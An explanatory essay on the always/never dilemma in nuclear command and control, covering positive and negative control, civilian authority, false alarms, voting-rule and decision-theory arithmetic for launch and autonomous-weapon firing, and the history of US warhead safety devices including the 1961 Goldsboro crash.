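# The always/never dilemma in nuclear command and in autonomous weapons

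## The two demands and the vocabulary of weapons control

The always/never dilemma in nuclear command is the conflict between two requirements that a state has for its weapons. The always requirement is that a weapon work whenever a legitimate authority orders its use. The never requirement is that nothing and nobody set it off by accident, by mistake or without that authority. Many measures that serve one requirement weaken the other. Extra layers of approval, for instance, make a rogue launch harder but also slow the response to an attack. Weapons that find and attack targets on their own now raise a version of the same problem.

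*Commanding and Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (Mian, 2012) points out that armies ask much the same of any weapon they deploy. Deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it, makes these demands severe for nuclear weapons. Strategists usually hold that the threat is credible only if retaliation is certain in all circumstances, including after a surprise attack (as in *When the world's at stake*, War on the Rocks). A rival who believes it could escape retaliation by first killing the other side's leaders or cutting their communications has a reason to strike first. An arsenal that will probably work may therefore not be enough. Yet a single launch in error could start the war that the arsenal exists to prevent, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

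The American political scientist Peter Feaver named the always/never dilemma and set it out in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a study of civilian control over US nuclear weapons. A year later Scott Sagan restated it in *The Limits of Safety*, a history of accidents and false alarms in the US nuclear forces. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces the passage in which Sagan wrote that political leaders had asked the military commands "to do the impossible". The leaders wanted forces able to destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, at any hour of any day, whether the United States struck first or had just suffered a catastrophic attack. They also wanted those forces never to have a serious accident, an accidental detonation or an unauthorised use. Sagan judged that the commands did worse than the public knew at the time but better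 than anyone should have expected, and he attributed their failures to limits that no organisation escapes.

Officials have since taken up the phrase. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, sets the standard that a weapon has to explode at its target every time the president authorises its use, and must not explode for any other reason. A note adds that insiders call this the "always/never rule". In Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never*, a documentary about its own work, a senior manager says that the idea still pervades the laboratory, which developed coded locks for American warheads. However, Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer interviewed for the film, thought that control of the most destructive US forces had leaned "much more strongly toward always" for decades. Burr's (2014) *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents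 Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* quotes this judgement alongside a complaint that most of Blair's evidence was cut from the film.

### Positive and negative control

Specialists divide the measures that serve the two demands into positive control, which gets a valid order to the weapon and ensures that its crew carries it out, and negative control, which prevents use without a valid order. According to Mian, positive control depends on a chain of early warning, procedures for judging the size and nature of an attack, command centres, communications, and armed units that can still act when the message arrives. Negative control depends on where and how a state keeps its weapons, on the design of the warheads, and on rules such as requiring at least two people for any work on a weapon, each able to spot a wrong or unauthorised step. Mian writes that positive control describes how the system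 should behave in war, while negative control is the stronger constraint in peacetime.

Mian wants to withhold the ability to fire as well as the authority, so that a physical barrier, and not only orders, stops a crew from firing without approval. But someone must eventually be able to fire. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3*, an essay on the command systems of smaller nuclear powers, therefore treats the balance between positive and negative control as a matter of timing. Every nuclear state hands over the ability to fire at some point, but some do it in peacetime, some early in a crisis and some deep into a war.

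US Strategic Command, which plans and directs American nuclear operations, also treats "always" as a probability. It requires the armed services to estimate how likely crews are to receive a valid order and take every step needed to commit a weapon. Hayes (2026) obtained the 2020 instruction containing this requirement and examines it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*. For one radio link, between airborne command posts and missile silos, the instruction rates 99 per cent connectivity over a year as satisfactory and anything below 96 per cent as unacceptable. The services' estimates remain classified. Strategic Command also leaves them out of its figure for weapon reliability, and Hayes concludes that the overall probability of a successful positive control operation is unknown.

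Readers of military documents should be careful with the term "positive control", because soldiers use it for several other things:

- In air traffic, U.S. Air Force doctrine reserves it for the continuous identification, tracking and direction of aircraft in a given airspace.
- In the custody of warheads, the Department of Defense lists it beside safety and security, and means by it roughly that the custodian never loses hold of the weapon. That is closer to negative control.
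- For bombers, it was the name of a launch system that President Eisenhower approved in 1958, as the National Security Archive records. The U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* (1958) describes the idea under the label "Fail Safe": the alert force would take off, but would not continue to its targets without a specific instruction to do so.

The bomber system served both demands. The aircraft took off early to get clear of their vulnerable bases, then waited for a further instruction before attacking, to guard against starting a war on a false alarm.

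### Three kinds of unwanted use

The never requirement covers three different failures, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

Accidental use is the unintended launch or detonation of a weapon. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) attributes it to mishandling, poor design or some other unintended cause. The remedy is mostly engineering. The Department of Defense distinguishes safety engineering, which examines how things fail, from reliability engineering, which examines what must work. For example, safety requires that a warhead stay inert in a burning aircraft even if nobody is there to intervene.

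Unauthorised use occurs when the people who hold a weapon fire it without approval from political leaders. In Arceneaux's two scenarios, they either mean to defy the chain of command or are about to be overrun by enemy troops and do not stop to ask. Burr recounts a case that shows how weak the safeguards once were. In late 1960 Harold Agnew, a senior staff member at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited an airbase in West Germany and saw American nuclear bombs on German fighter-bombers, guarded by a young US soldier. Agnew asked what the soldier would do if the pilots came running out to take off and nobody had told him it was all right. The soldier was not sure, and Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs. Later measures included the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock on the weapon, and closer screening of personnel. By Mian's figures, between 1975 and 1990 the United States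 each year disqualified 3 to 5 per cent of the people it had previously cleared for nuclear work, for reasons ranging from drug and alcohol problems to poor attitude.

Fireproof warheads and coded locks do not prevent mistaken-but-authorised use, in which the right person gives a valid order for a bad reason. The right code opens the lock whether or not the attack is real. *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System* (Davis, 2019) describes how the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call at three in the morning on 9 November 1979 reporting a large-scale Soviet attack. A second call confirmed the attack, but a third said it was a false alarm. If the third call had come too late, the president might have ordered retaliation for an attack that had never happened, and every officer in the chain of command would have been right to obey.

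Under the usual short formula, that weapons should never launch without proper authorisation, such a launch would count as a success. The never requirement has to include mistakes, or it misses what may be the worst case. Davis, a former Pentagon official, similarly argues that a decision must be legitimate, rational and well informed as well as authorised, and that most of the effort has gone into carrying out whatever the president decides. Davis proposes that planners should assume a response to a surprise attack can wait many hours, stop treating launch under attack as the default, and require an independent authority to assent before any first use. The advice to wait is sound only if leaders and communications would survive those hours, and the always requirement makes planners doubt that they would.

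### Civilian control

Feaver later added a third demand. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a chapter by Feaver and Geers comparing nuclear and cyber operations, describes a "trilemma" in which weapons must always be available, never go off wrongly, and remain under civilian control far stricter than anything that applies to conventional arms. In practice, civilian control can conflict with both of the other demands, even though it may seem to be simply part of "never".

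In the United States, only the president can order nuclear use. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* remarks that some might call this maximum civilian control. The rule strains "always" because an attack could kill the president, in which case authority passes to the vice president, then the Speaker of the House, then the president pro tempore of the Senate and on through the cabinet. Feaver and Geers doubt that more than a handful of these people would be ready to manage a nuclear war, and they think the succession could move too slowly in an extreme crisis. The rule strained "never" in the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency, when, in Davis's summary, Nixon was drinking heavily, short of sleep, depressed and anxious, and still held sole authority. The defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told the military not to act on White House orders, especially nuclear ones,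 unless he or the secretary of state had cleared them. (In a later interview Schlesinger gave a milder version, in which the worry was about hot-headed aides.) If the report is right, an appointed official guarded against a disastrous order by overriding the elected president and making every valid order harder to carry out.

Pre-delegation gives subordinates permission in advance to fire under stated conditions. Feaver and Geers judge that it favours "always" over both "never" and civilian control.

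### Why accidents persist

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied nuclear power plants and other hazardous technologies, gave the best-known reason for thinking that better engineering and stricter discipline cannot remove the dilemma. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie 2014) summarises his argument. Parts fail in almost every system. In a complex system, small failures can combine in sequences that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, there is no slack between the parts, so trouble in one passes straight to the next. A system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident that its operators cannot control. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system and need no unusual negligence. The two demands of the always/never dilemma push a nuclear force towards both properties.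 Forces that must answer within minutes leave no slack, and each added sensor, backup or safeguard is one more part that can interact with the rest. On 3 June 1980, a computer chip failed at the headquarters of the North American air defence command, and screens there showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Staff needed some time to establish that it was false. Taking missiles off high alert would loosen the coupling, but only by making the force slower to respond.

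Scholars of "high reliability" disagree, arguing that good design, constant training and duplicated parts can make even very dangerous operations extremely safe. They could point out that no nuclear weapon has yet detonated by accident. Sagan tested both theories against the US record and found an organisation of the kind Perrow described, in which safety was one goal among several and people learned poorly from near misses. The absence of accidental detonations is weaker evidence of safety if luck contributed to it, though it does suggest that the safeguards were worth having. Borrie warns that automation can help operators but can also leave them less able to correct a small fault, or hide the fault altogether.

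### Autonomous weapons, consent and veto

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human input. The US directive on autonomy in weapons uses nearly the same words. Selecting a target means picking out the particular object to attack, and engaging it means firing at it or flying into it. A weapon can be uncrewed without being autonomous, as with a drone whose distant pilot chooses each target. A gun on a crewed ship may be autonomous if it can find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself.

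Governments have at least stated positions on human control of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that artificial intelligence must never supplant human judgement in nuclear launches (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). The US Congress also called for a human in the loop in its defence act for 2025 (cited in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*). These commitments leave open how much a commander may hand over to a conventional drone or an air-defence battery.

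A person can supervise such a weapon in two ways. Under human consent, the weapon waits for a person's approval before it fires. Under human veto, it fires unless a person stops it. The same operator can be watching the same screen in both cases, but if that operator is dead, distracted or undecided, the weapon holds fire under consent and fires under veto. Consent therefore leans towards "never" and veto towards "always". A weapon under veto also meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, because it needs no further input to attack. A weapon that must wait for consent does not meet it, even if its software found the target.

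If an enemy jams the link to the operator, neither consent nor a veto can get through. Whoever set the weapon's rules has already decided whether it will then hold fire, even against a real attacker, or fire with nobody able to stop it. If the link works but an incoming missile is seconds away, a weapon that waits for consent may not fire in time, and one that fires unless vetoed may leave the operator too little time to notice that the "missile" is an airliner.

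## Why preventing one error tends to cause the other

A rule for firing a weapon can go wrong in two ways. In a failed release, the weapon does not fire even though a legitimate authority ordered its use or would have ordered it. In a wrongful release, the weapon fires without valid authority or at something the authority did not mean to hit. A state must make failed releases rare to meet the always requirement and wrongful releases rare to meet the never requirement.

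The two error rates are connected because people and sensors have to rely on ambiguous evidence. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling (1980), an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, describes a warning system that can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane. If the staff decide to respond on less evidence, they will miss fewer planes but launch more attacks because of seagulls. Schelling presumed that more money and ingenuity could reduce both errors. For a given budget, however, reducing one error generally increases the other.

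Changing a force's standard of evidence reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while better radar or a better procedure can reduce both.

Choosing when to launch nuclear missiles largely means trading the risk of an accidental strike against the risk of being unable to respond to an attack. In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) compared four launch policies for the United States, ranging from launch only after enemy warheads have landed to launch on warning. For each policy, they proposed a way to compute the probability of an accidental strike and the probability of being unable to respond, either because the warning and command system had malfunctioned or because the attack had destroyed part of the force. A country that waits for impact will rarely launch on a false alarm, because it has physical evidence of an attack, but it may have fewer missiles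 left to fire. Launching on warning protects the missiles but makes the country more vulnerable to a false alarm caused by a computer fault.

Turner (1969), in *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, describes the same conflict. Launch on warning would need a system that detects an attack with some degree of certainty and identifies the attacker with near certainty, yet almost never gives a false warning. Turner remarks that these requirements "work against each other". Turner's partial solution is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. Commanders could respond to weak evidence by putting forces on alert, to stronger evidence by sending bombers into the air, and only to the strongest by launching missiles. They can tolerate many more false alarms when the response is minor and reversible.

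The two error rates are also measured differently. A failed release can occur only after a valid order, which a nuclear force may never receive, while a wrongful release can happen on any day. Schelling therefore suggests measuring false alarms per unit of time and missed attacks per attack. If something that could be mistaken for an order turns up 100 times a year, and each instance has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a wrongful release, the chance of a wrongful release is about 1 per cent a year.

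### Voting rules

Suppose that officers in a launch crew err independently, and that each carries out a valid order with probability 0.99. When there is no valid order but something could pass for one, each mistakenly acts on it with probability 0.001. The figures here and in the examples below are illustrations, not estimates for any real force. A crew of one would have a failed release rate of 1 per cent and a wrongful release rate of 0.1 per cent.

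Adding a second officer makes one error less likely and the other more likely. If both must act, wrongful release falls to 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, but failed release rises to 1.99 per cent because either officer can block a valid order. If either may act alone, failed release falls to 0.01 per cent, but wrongful release roughly doubles, to 0.2 per cent. Nuclear forces generally prefer to require both, which they call the two-person rule. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, add that this rule also means an attacker has to compromise two insiders instead of one.

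Requiring a majority of three officers makes both errors rarer than relying on one officer, so reducing one error does not have to increase the other. A valid order fails only if at least two of the three fail to act, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent. The same calculation for wrongful release gives about three in a million.

| Who must act | Failed release | Wrongful release, independent errors | Wrongful release, with a 1-in-10,000 shared false message |
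|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | 1% | 1,000 per million | 1,100 per million |
| Both of two | 1.99% | 1 per million | 101 per million |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 1,999 per million | 2,099 per million |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 3 per million | 103 per million |
| Three of five | 0.001% | 0.01 per million | 100 per million |

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) gives a general formula for the chance that a committee approves a proposal. The paper is about firms choosing investment projects, but the same arithmetic applies here. If each of n members approves with probability p, the chance that at least k approve is the sum, from j = k to n, of [n! / (j!(n − j)!)] × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j). Raising k while n stays fixed makes the committee less likely to approve anything, good or bad, so it reduces wrong approvals but increases wrong refusals. Enlarging the committee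 and adjusting k to suit can improve its decisions, but it takes more people's time and, in a missile crew, adds delay.

The best rule also depends on how often each kind of occasion arises and how bad each error is. Sah and Stiglitz combine these in one ratio. For weapons, it is the number of false occasions times the loss from a wrongful release, divided by the number of valid orders times the loss from a failed one. With the figures above, requiring all three officers to act leads to a failed release on 2.97 per cent of valid orders and a wrongful release on one in a billion false occasions. That rule beats two of three only when the ratio exceeds about 9,800. A hundred false occasions a year against one valid order a century gives a ratio of 10,000, even if the two errors are equally bad. A force that seldom expects a real order may therefore have good reason to accept a fair number of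 failed releases.

Unreliable parts can make a reliable whole, but it may take a great many of them. A relay, an electrically operated switch, can stay open when it should close or close when it should stay open, much as an officer can fail to act or act wrongly. Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, showed that enough relays, properly arranged, can make a circuit as reliable as desired, however poor each relay is. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, explains that repeating a calculation and taking a majority vote is not enough, because the part that counts the votes is unreliable too. The mathematician John von Neumann found a way around this. In one of his examples, cutting a component's error rate from one in 200 to one in 10^20 took 60,000 times as many parts.

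### One false message for everyone

The good results above depend on the officers erring independently. Suppose that, on one occasion in 10,000, a single false message deceives all of them and they all act on it. Wrongful release under two of three then rises from three in a million to 103 in a million. Requiring three of five lowers it only to 100 in a million, and requiring fifty of ninety-nine would give about the same rate. No voting rule can bring the rate below that if everyone voting believes the message and acts on it.

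On 9 November 1979, the night of the calls to Zbigniew Brzezinski, a simulated Soviet attack got into the live warning computers of the North American air defence command. According to the National Security Archive, the false attack appeared at the same time on screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and at the national military command centre. The system was built to send such warnings automatically to command centres in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, according to an official report in the Archive's collection. Several headquarters could therefore see the same attack without any of them having separate evidence for it, so their agreement would do little to confirm it.

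Sensors can have the same problem. According to notes published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018) on a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later US defence secretary, duplicate sensors are very unlikely to give a false report on the same day by chance, but if they share a way of failing, the system may defeat its own purpose. Turner adds that when several sensors pick up one harmless event, the computer has to count it only once. Otherwise a small disturbance can look like a large attack, and the false-warning rate can be far above what the designers calculated. Adding sensors can therefore make the never requirement harder to meet.

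People can similarly link safeguards that are supposed to be separate. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, an article by Scott Sagan about guarding nuclear sites, warns that adding security forces can increase the risks they are meant to reduce. For instance, an extra guard may be the insider who lets thieves in, and a guard who knows that two others are watching may watch less carefully.

An enemy may be able to cause the shared error on purpose in weapons that run on machine learning. Avin and Amadae describe inputs that an adversary designs to make a trained model reliably err, for example by misclassifying an object in an image. If three drones run the same software and see the same decoy, their agreement is closer to one independent judgment than to three.

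A force can lower the floor by checking the message against a source that does not share its faults. If this check catches 99 of every 100 false messages, the floor drops to one in a million. But if it also wrongly rejects one valid order in 100, the chance of a failed release under the two-of-three rule rises from 0.03 to about 1.03 per cent, so checking the message involves the same trade-off.

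Failed release also has a minimum probability, because a valid order may not reach anyone. If the chance of that is one in 1,000, no rule among the officers can bring failed release below 0.1 per cent. In Hayes's example, a missile works with probability 0.90 and its crew has a 0.85 chance of receiving a valid order and acting on it, so the chance that the whole chain works is 0.765.

### Acting on silence

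When the link fails completely, the crew or the weapon receives nothing and has to follow a default. A fail-safe default makes a weapon hold fire when orders or information are missing, while a fail-deadly default makes or lets it fire. The American bombers that waited for a further instruction followed a fail-safe default. The Soviet Perimeter system, which Davis describes as a means of assuring retaliation if an attack cut off the leadership, was closer to fail-deadly. A fail-safe default protects only against wrongful release, and it causes a failed release whenever a valid order doesn't get through.

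Three quantities determine which default does less harm:

- p is the probability, given silence, that use is or would be authorised.
- B is the loss from not firing when use is or would be authorised.
- C is the cost of firing wrongly.

Holding fire has an expected loss of pB and firing has an expected loss of (1 − p)C, so firing is better only when the odds p/(1 − p) exceed C/B. Schelling derived the same kind of criterion for a state deciding whether to attack because it fears a surprise attack. His criterion compares the odds of being attacked with the ratio of the loss from wrongly attacking to the loss from wrongly failing to attack. For firing to be better, p has to be above one half if B and C are equal, and above about 91 per cent if C is ten times B.

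How much silence should change p, the probability of attack, depends on what causes the silence. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats this probability as a degree of belief, revised as imperfect signals arrive. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds of an attack equal the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the signal is if there has been an attack than if there has not.

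Suppose that before the silence there was a 1 per cent chance of a real attack to which the leaders would want to respond. Suppose also that half of such attacks cut the link, while ordinary faults cut it in 0.5 per cent of other cases, so that silence is 100 times more likely after an attack. In 10,000 situations of this kind, the 100 real attacks produce 50 silences and the 9,900 other cases produce about 50 more. The silence therefore raises p from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent. Firing would then make sense only if a wrongful release were no worse than a failed one, which few people would accept for nuclear weapons.

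Now suppose that somebody jams the link whether or not an attack has taken place. All 10,000 situations are silent and the same 100 involve a real attack, so p stays at 1 per cent. Firing is now better only if holding fire would be at least 99 times as bad as firing wrongly, although the crew hears the same thing in both cases.

Real silences may have mixed causes. Paul Bracken, in a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (2024), says that the US military fully expects and plans to attack enemy communications, and that communications may also fail as collateral damage from attacks on other targets. Jamming may also be some evidence of an attack, since Turner notes that deliberate interference with warning systems can be a sign that one is coming. If jamming were five times as likely before a real attack as at other times, detecting it would raise p from 1 to about 5 per cent,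 which is still far too low to justify firing.

Waiting is often better than either firing or giving up. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) models an analyst who can raise the alarm immediately or wait for more information. More information can reduce both errors, and the length of time without contact is itself informative. If technicians usually repair a link within an hour, five minutes without contact means little, but a whole day is more significant. Davis's proposal to plan for a delay of many hours relies on waiting, which is an option only for a force that can survive the delay.

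### A drone already on its way

The same rule can favour firing when the weapon is a drone that a commander has already sent to attack. That decision makes the starting probability high. The main doubts during silence are whether the commander has tried to call the drone back and whether the object in front of it is the intended target. Suppose p was 90 per cent before a jammer cut the link, and the jamming provides no evidence about either doubt. Then p is still 90 per cent, and the odds are 9 to 1.

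If a wrongful strike is five times as bad as a failed one, as it might be for a radar vehicle alone in open country, the drone should attack, because the expected loss is 0.9B from holding fire and 0.5B from firing. If the same vehicle stands beside a block of flats, a wrongful strike might be 50 times as bad as a failed one. The link, the software and the chance of error are the same, but the expected loss from firing rises to 5B, so the drone should hold fire unless p is above about 98 per cent.

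A fixed default for all link losses would therefore get one of these cases wrong. The probability p was 90 per cent when the link failed, but it falls as vehicles move and commanders change their minds. If wrongly attacking is five times as bad as wrongly holding back, the drone should stop attacking once p drops below about 83 per cent. So a commander who allows attacks after link loss must also decide when that permission expires.

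### What the model leaves out

An enemy can change the probabilities treated above as fixed. If drones hold fire whenever they lose contact, the enemy has a strong incentive to jam them, and the rate of failed release can approach 100 per cent even if the link rarely fails by itself. If drones fire on link loss, jamming saves fewer targets, and the enemy may instead use decoys or park its vehicles among civilians. In a conventional war against a nuclear power with a fail-deadly default, an attack on communications could set off the weapons it was meant to disable. Bracken complains that military plans for such attacks do not account for the escalation that may follow.

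Each side's precautions can also make the other more afraid of attack. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling's first analysis of the problem, examines whether this can happen between rational players. In the version with imperfect warning systems, a side that thinks an attack more likely accepts a higher risk of false alarm to miss fewer real attacks. This makes it more dangerous to its rival, which tends to adjust in the same way. Depending on the values assumed, these adjustments may level off or keep escalating.

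A second omission is deterrence. Once enemy warheads have landed, retaliation cannot undo the damage, so if B counts only what firing achieves at that point, the rule will usually favour holding fire. An enemy who knew this would have less to fear from striking first. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) describes a tension in nuclear command between the risks of deliberate and inadvertent use. Procedures that make an accidental launch less likely may make a deliberate attack more tempting. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports three studies, with British members of parliament among the participants. All three found at least some evidence that states may gain coercive power from automated nuclear launch systems, though the results were not consistent.

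More readiness to fire does not always strengthen deterrence. Jon Lindsay, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), points out that a weapon that might go off even if nobody has crossed a red line gives the other side little reason to respect the line. Turner doubted that raising the chance of detecting an attack from 95 to 99 per cent would do much for deterrence, because a leader willing to attack despite a 95 per cent chance of detection would probably attack even if detection were certain. Schelling suggests that a known chance of failed release can be stabilising, just as a householder facing an armed burglar has less reason to shoot first if the burglar's ammunition may be wet. These arguments weaken the case for pursuing the last few percentage points of "always" whatever the consequences, though they offer little reassurance to a state whose rival thinks it could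 destroy most of that state's forces.

Finally, nobody knows the probabilities. In the nuclear example, silence was 100 times more likely after a real attack, which raised p to 50 per cent. At ten times, p would be 9 per cent, and at 1,000 times, 91 per cent. No country has ever lost contact with its nuclear forces because of a nuclear attack, so there is no record to help choose between these figures. Carter argued, in an analysis that Hayes endorses, that even the chance of a message getting through in a nuclear war has no useful single value, because it would change from hour to hour as aircraft moved, batteries ran down and ground stations were destroyed. According to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), reliable risk analysis requires a realistic and in principle complete description of how the present could lead to the outcomes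 of concern. The National Academies also observe that there is little direct evidence about nuclear war and that the adversaries are intelligent and adapt.

The losses, B and C, are even harder to estimate. In the nuclear case, both may run to millions of lives, and a small change in the value placed on a retaliatory strike that saves nobody can reverse the answer. Armies that use drones have better data, because links fail often enough for the failures to be counted and investigators can sometimes establish what a strike hit. But these data cover only the jammers and decoys that the enemy has used so far.

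## Locks and safety devices inside nuclear weapons

Engineers have worked for decades to a numerical limit on the probability that a warhead explodes by accident, although nobody has a usable probability for nuclear war. Safety devices protect against accidental explosions caused by crashes, fires, lightning and faulty parts. Engineers treat unauthorized use, including by thieves, allied pilots and the weapon's own crew, as a separate problem and guard against it with measures called use control.

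Many locks and safety devices are switches that block the firing circuit by staying open until something closes them. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, Stevens (2001), a safety engineer for three decades, explains why Sandia gave safety and use control separate hardware and separate teams. A safety switch should close as late as practical, once the crew has irrevocably committed the weapon to its target, whereas a use-control switch should close as soon as practical after a valid order arrives, so that the weapon is ready. A single switch would therefore close at the wrong time for one of the two purposes.

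### From separate cores to sealed weapons

In early American bombs, the nuclear material sat in a separate capsule, which the crew usually inserted during the flight. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, call this the ultimate in detonation safety, because no nuclear weapon existed until somebody assembled it. A bomber that crashed near Albuquerque in 1950 carried a bomb that could not have produced a nuclear explosion.

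In the later 1950s the United States moved to sealed weapons, which left the factory with the nuclear material and high explosive already together. Inserting a capsule before use took time that a surprise attack might not allow, and it was impossible on a missile in flight. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor", but engineers at Sandia were less comfortable. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) summarises a 1959 study in which they described safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", because a useful weapon required some compromise on safety. General Thomas Power, who led Strategic Air Command, also wrote in 1959 of finding "a point of balance" between safety and the need for reliability and quick reaction.

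The safety switches of the period were mostly motor-driven, and designers kept critical wires well apart. They also assumed that a short circuit would disable the weapon and that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuit. Plummer and Greenwood write that some of these assumptions had no technical basis. A short circuit might instead cause more damage, with unpredictable results.

### The Goldsboro crash

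On 24 January 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, after its right wing failed. Five of the eight crew members survived. Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each of several megatons, fell from the aircraft as it broke up. One came down by parachute with little damage, while the other fell free and broke apart on impact. According to Stevens, searchers dug to 50 feet in waterlogged farmland without recovering one part, which contained uranium, and the Air Force then bought the right to control digging there.

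Sandia's February 1961 analysis, which the National Security Archive obtained, describes what happened inside the bombs. The aircraft's break-up pulled out the first bomb's safing pins, its generator began to supply power, and the fuzing sequence started much as it would have after a deliberate drop. The bomb did not detonate because its arm/safe switch was at "safe". The second bomb's parachute did not open, and its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned its arm/safe switch to "armed" but also damaged the electrical contacts.

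Readers of the analysis have disagreed about which bomb came closer to exploding. Boing Boing (2014) reproduced the Archive's first summary, according to which the second bomb could have detonated if the shock had not damaged the contacts. The Archive revised its account two days after posting it, and now holds that the first bomb came closer and the second was not close. The revision fits the evidence better because the second bomb lacked the high-voltage power it needed to fire.

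There is a larger disagreement about how close the first bomb came to a nuclear explosion. Officials long maintained that the public had been in little or no danger. In a 1969 memo, Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote that one "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the country and a major catastrophe. The journalist Eric Schlosser later obtained the memo, and Connecticut Public (2013) quoted it. Jones judged that three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed, according to Arms Control Wonk (2013). The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* adds that he concluded this model was not safe enough for airborne alert. Robert McNamara, defence secretary at the time of the crash, later said that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion. The Archive, however,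 points out that the switch worked as it was supposed to.

These accounts are compatible. The break-up of the aircraft had much the same effect on the bomb as a deliberate release, and several safeguards responded as they would have to one. In a Sandia film published by the Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013), the narrator describes power coming on as the weapon dropped. Safeguards that respond to the same event give little more protection than one of them would, just as several officers who believe the same false message are no better a check than one. Only the arm/safe switch still prevented a detonation, so the danger depended on how often that type of switch failed, and the Archive notes that it had failed in other incidents.

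A modification that would have improved the bombs' behaviour was already on its way to the Air Force before the crash. Stevens writes that after the crash, the Air Force took this type of bomb off deployment until technicians had completed the modification. It accepted a temporarily smaller ready force to reduce the risk of accident.

### The standards of 1968

Before 1968, a typical US military requirement limited the chance of a premature nuclear detonation from component failure to one in a million. It did not specify whether this meant per weapon, per year or for the whole arsenal. Carl Walske, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee between the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission, saw that if the figure applied to each weapon, an arsenal of 10,000 would have a one-in-100 chance of an accidental nuclear explosion, which no politician could defend.

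Walske's letter of 14 March 1968 set new limits. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, reproduces the wording:

- In normal storage and operation, the probability must not exceed 1 in 10^9 "per bomb (warhead) lifetime".
- In abnormal environments, such as a crash or fire, it must not exceed 1 in 10^6 "per warhead exposure or accident".

Both limits apply before a missile is launched or a bomb receives the signal that prepares it for arming. They cover detonations caused by malfunctioning components, not by a person who deliberately arms the weapon. Stevens reproduces a much looser limit of 1 in 10^4 for a missile warhead after launch but before its final arming signal.

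With 10,000 weapons, the first limit implies a chance of about one in 100,000 that any of them will detonate in normal conditions during their lifetimes. The National Security Archive instead describes the standard as a chance of one in a million per year for an arsenal of that size, covering both normal conditions and accidents. For normal conditions, the two figures agree if the weapons serve for ten years. But the letter sets no annual limit, and its accident limit applies separately to each weapon in each accident.

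The accident record cannot confirm that weapons meet such standards. Plummer and Greenwood count 32 accidents involving US nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none with even a partial nuclear detonation. If each accident had carried a 9 per cent chance of such a detonation, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance that none of the 32 produced one. Some of the early accidents involved bombs with no capsule inserted, which makes the record weaker evidence about sealed weapons.

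Wolfgang estimates that proving a failure rate of one in a million for a single device by testing would take tens or hundreds of thousands of test parts, far more than the weapons programme would ever build. Engineers instead put two devices in series, each with a failure rate of no more than one in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives a combined failure rate of no more than one in a million, but this calculation is valid only if the devices fail independently.

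A related standard, one-point safety, concerns the warhead's high explosive, which must detonate in a precisely controlled way for the weapon to work. A bullet or a crash is more likely to set it off at one point. The standard requires that if the explosive detonates at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

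The words "at any one point", in a definition that the Department of Defense sent in April 1968, meant that the design had to meet the one-in-a-million limit wherever the detonation began. Stevens recalls that designers had learned of a point where a detonation would have about a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a nuclear yield. Without that wording, they could still reach one in a million by multiplying this by another one in 1,000, for the chance that an accident would set off the explosive exactly there. Stevens thought the episode exposed a basic weakness in risk assessments that multiply such estimates.

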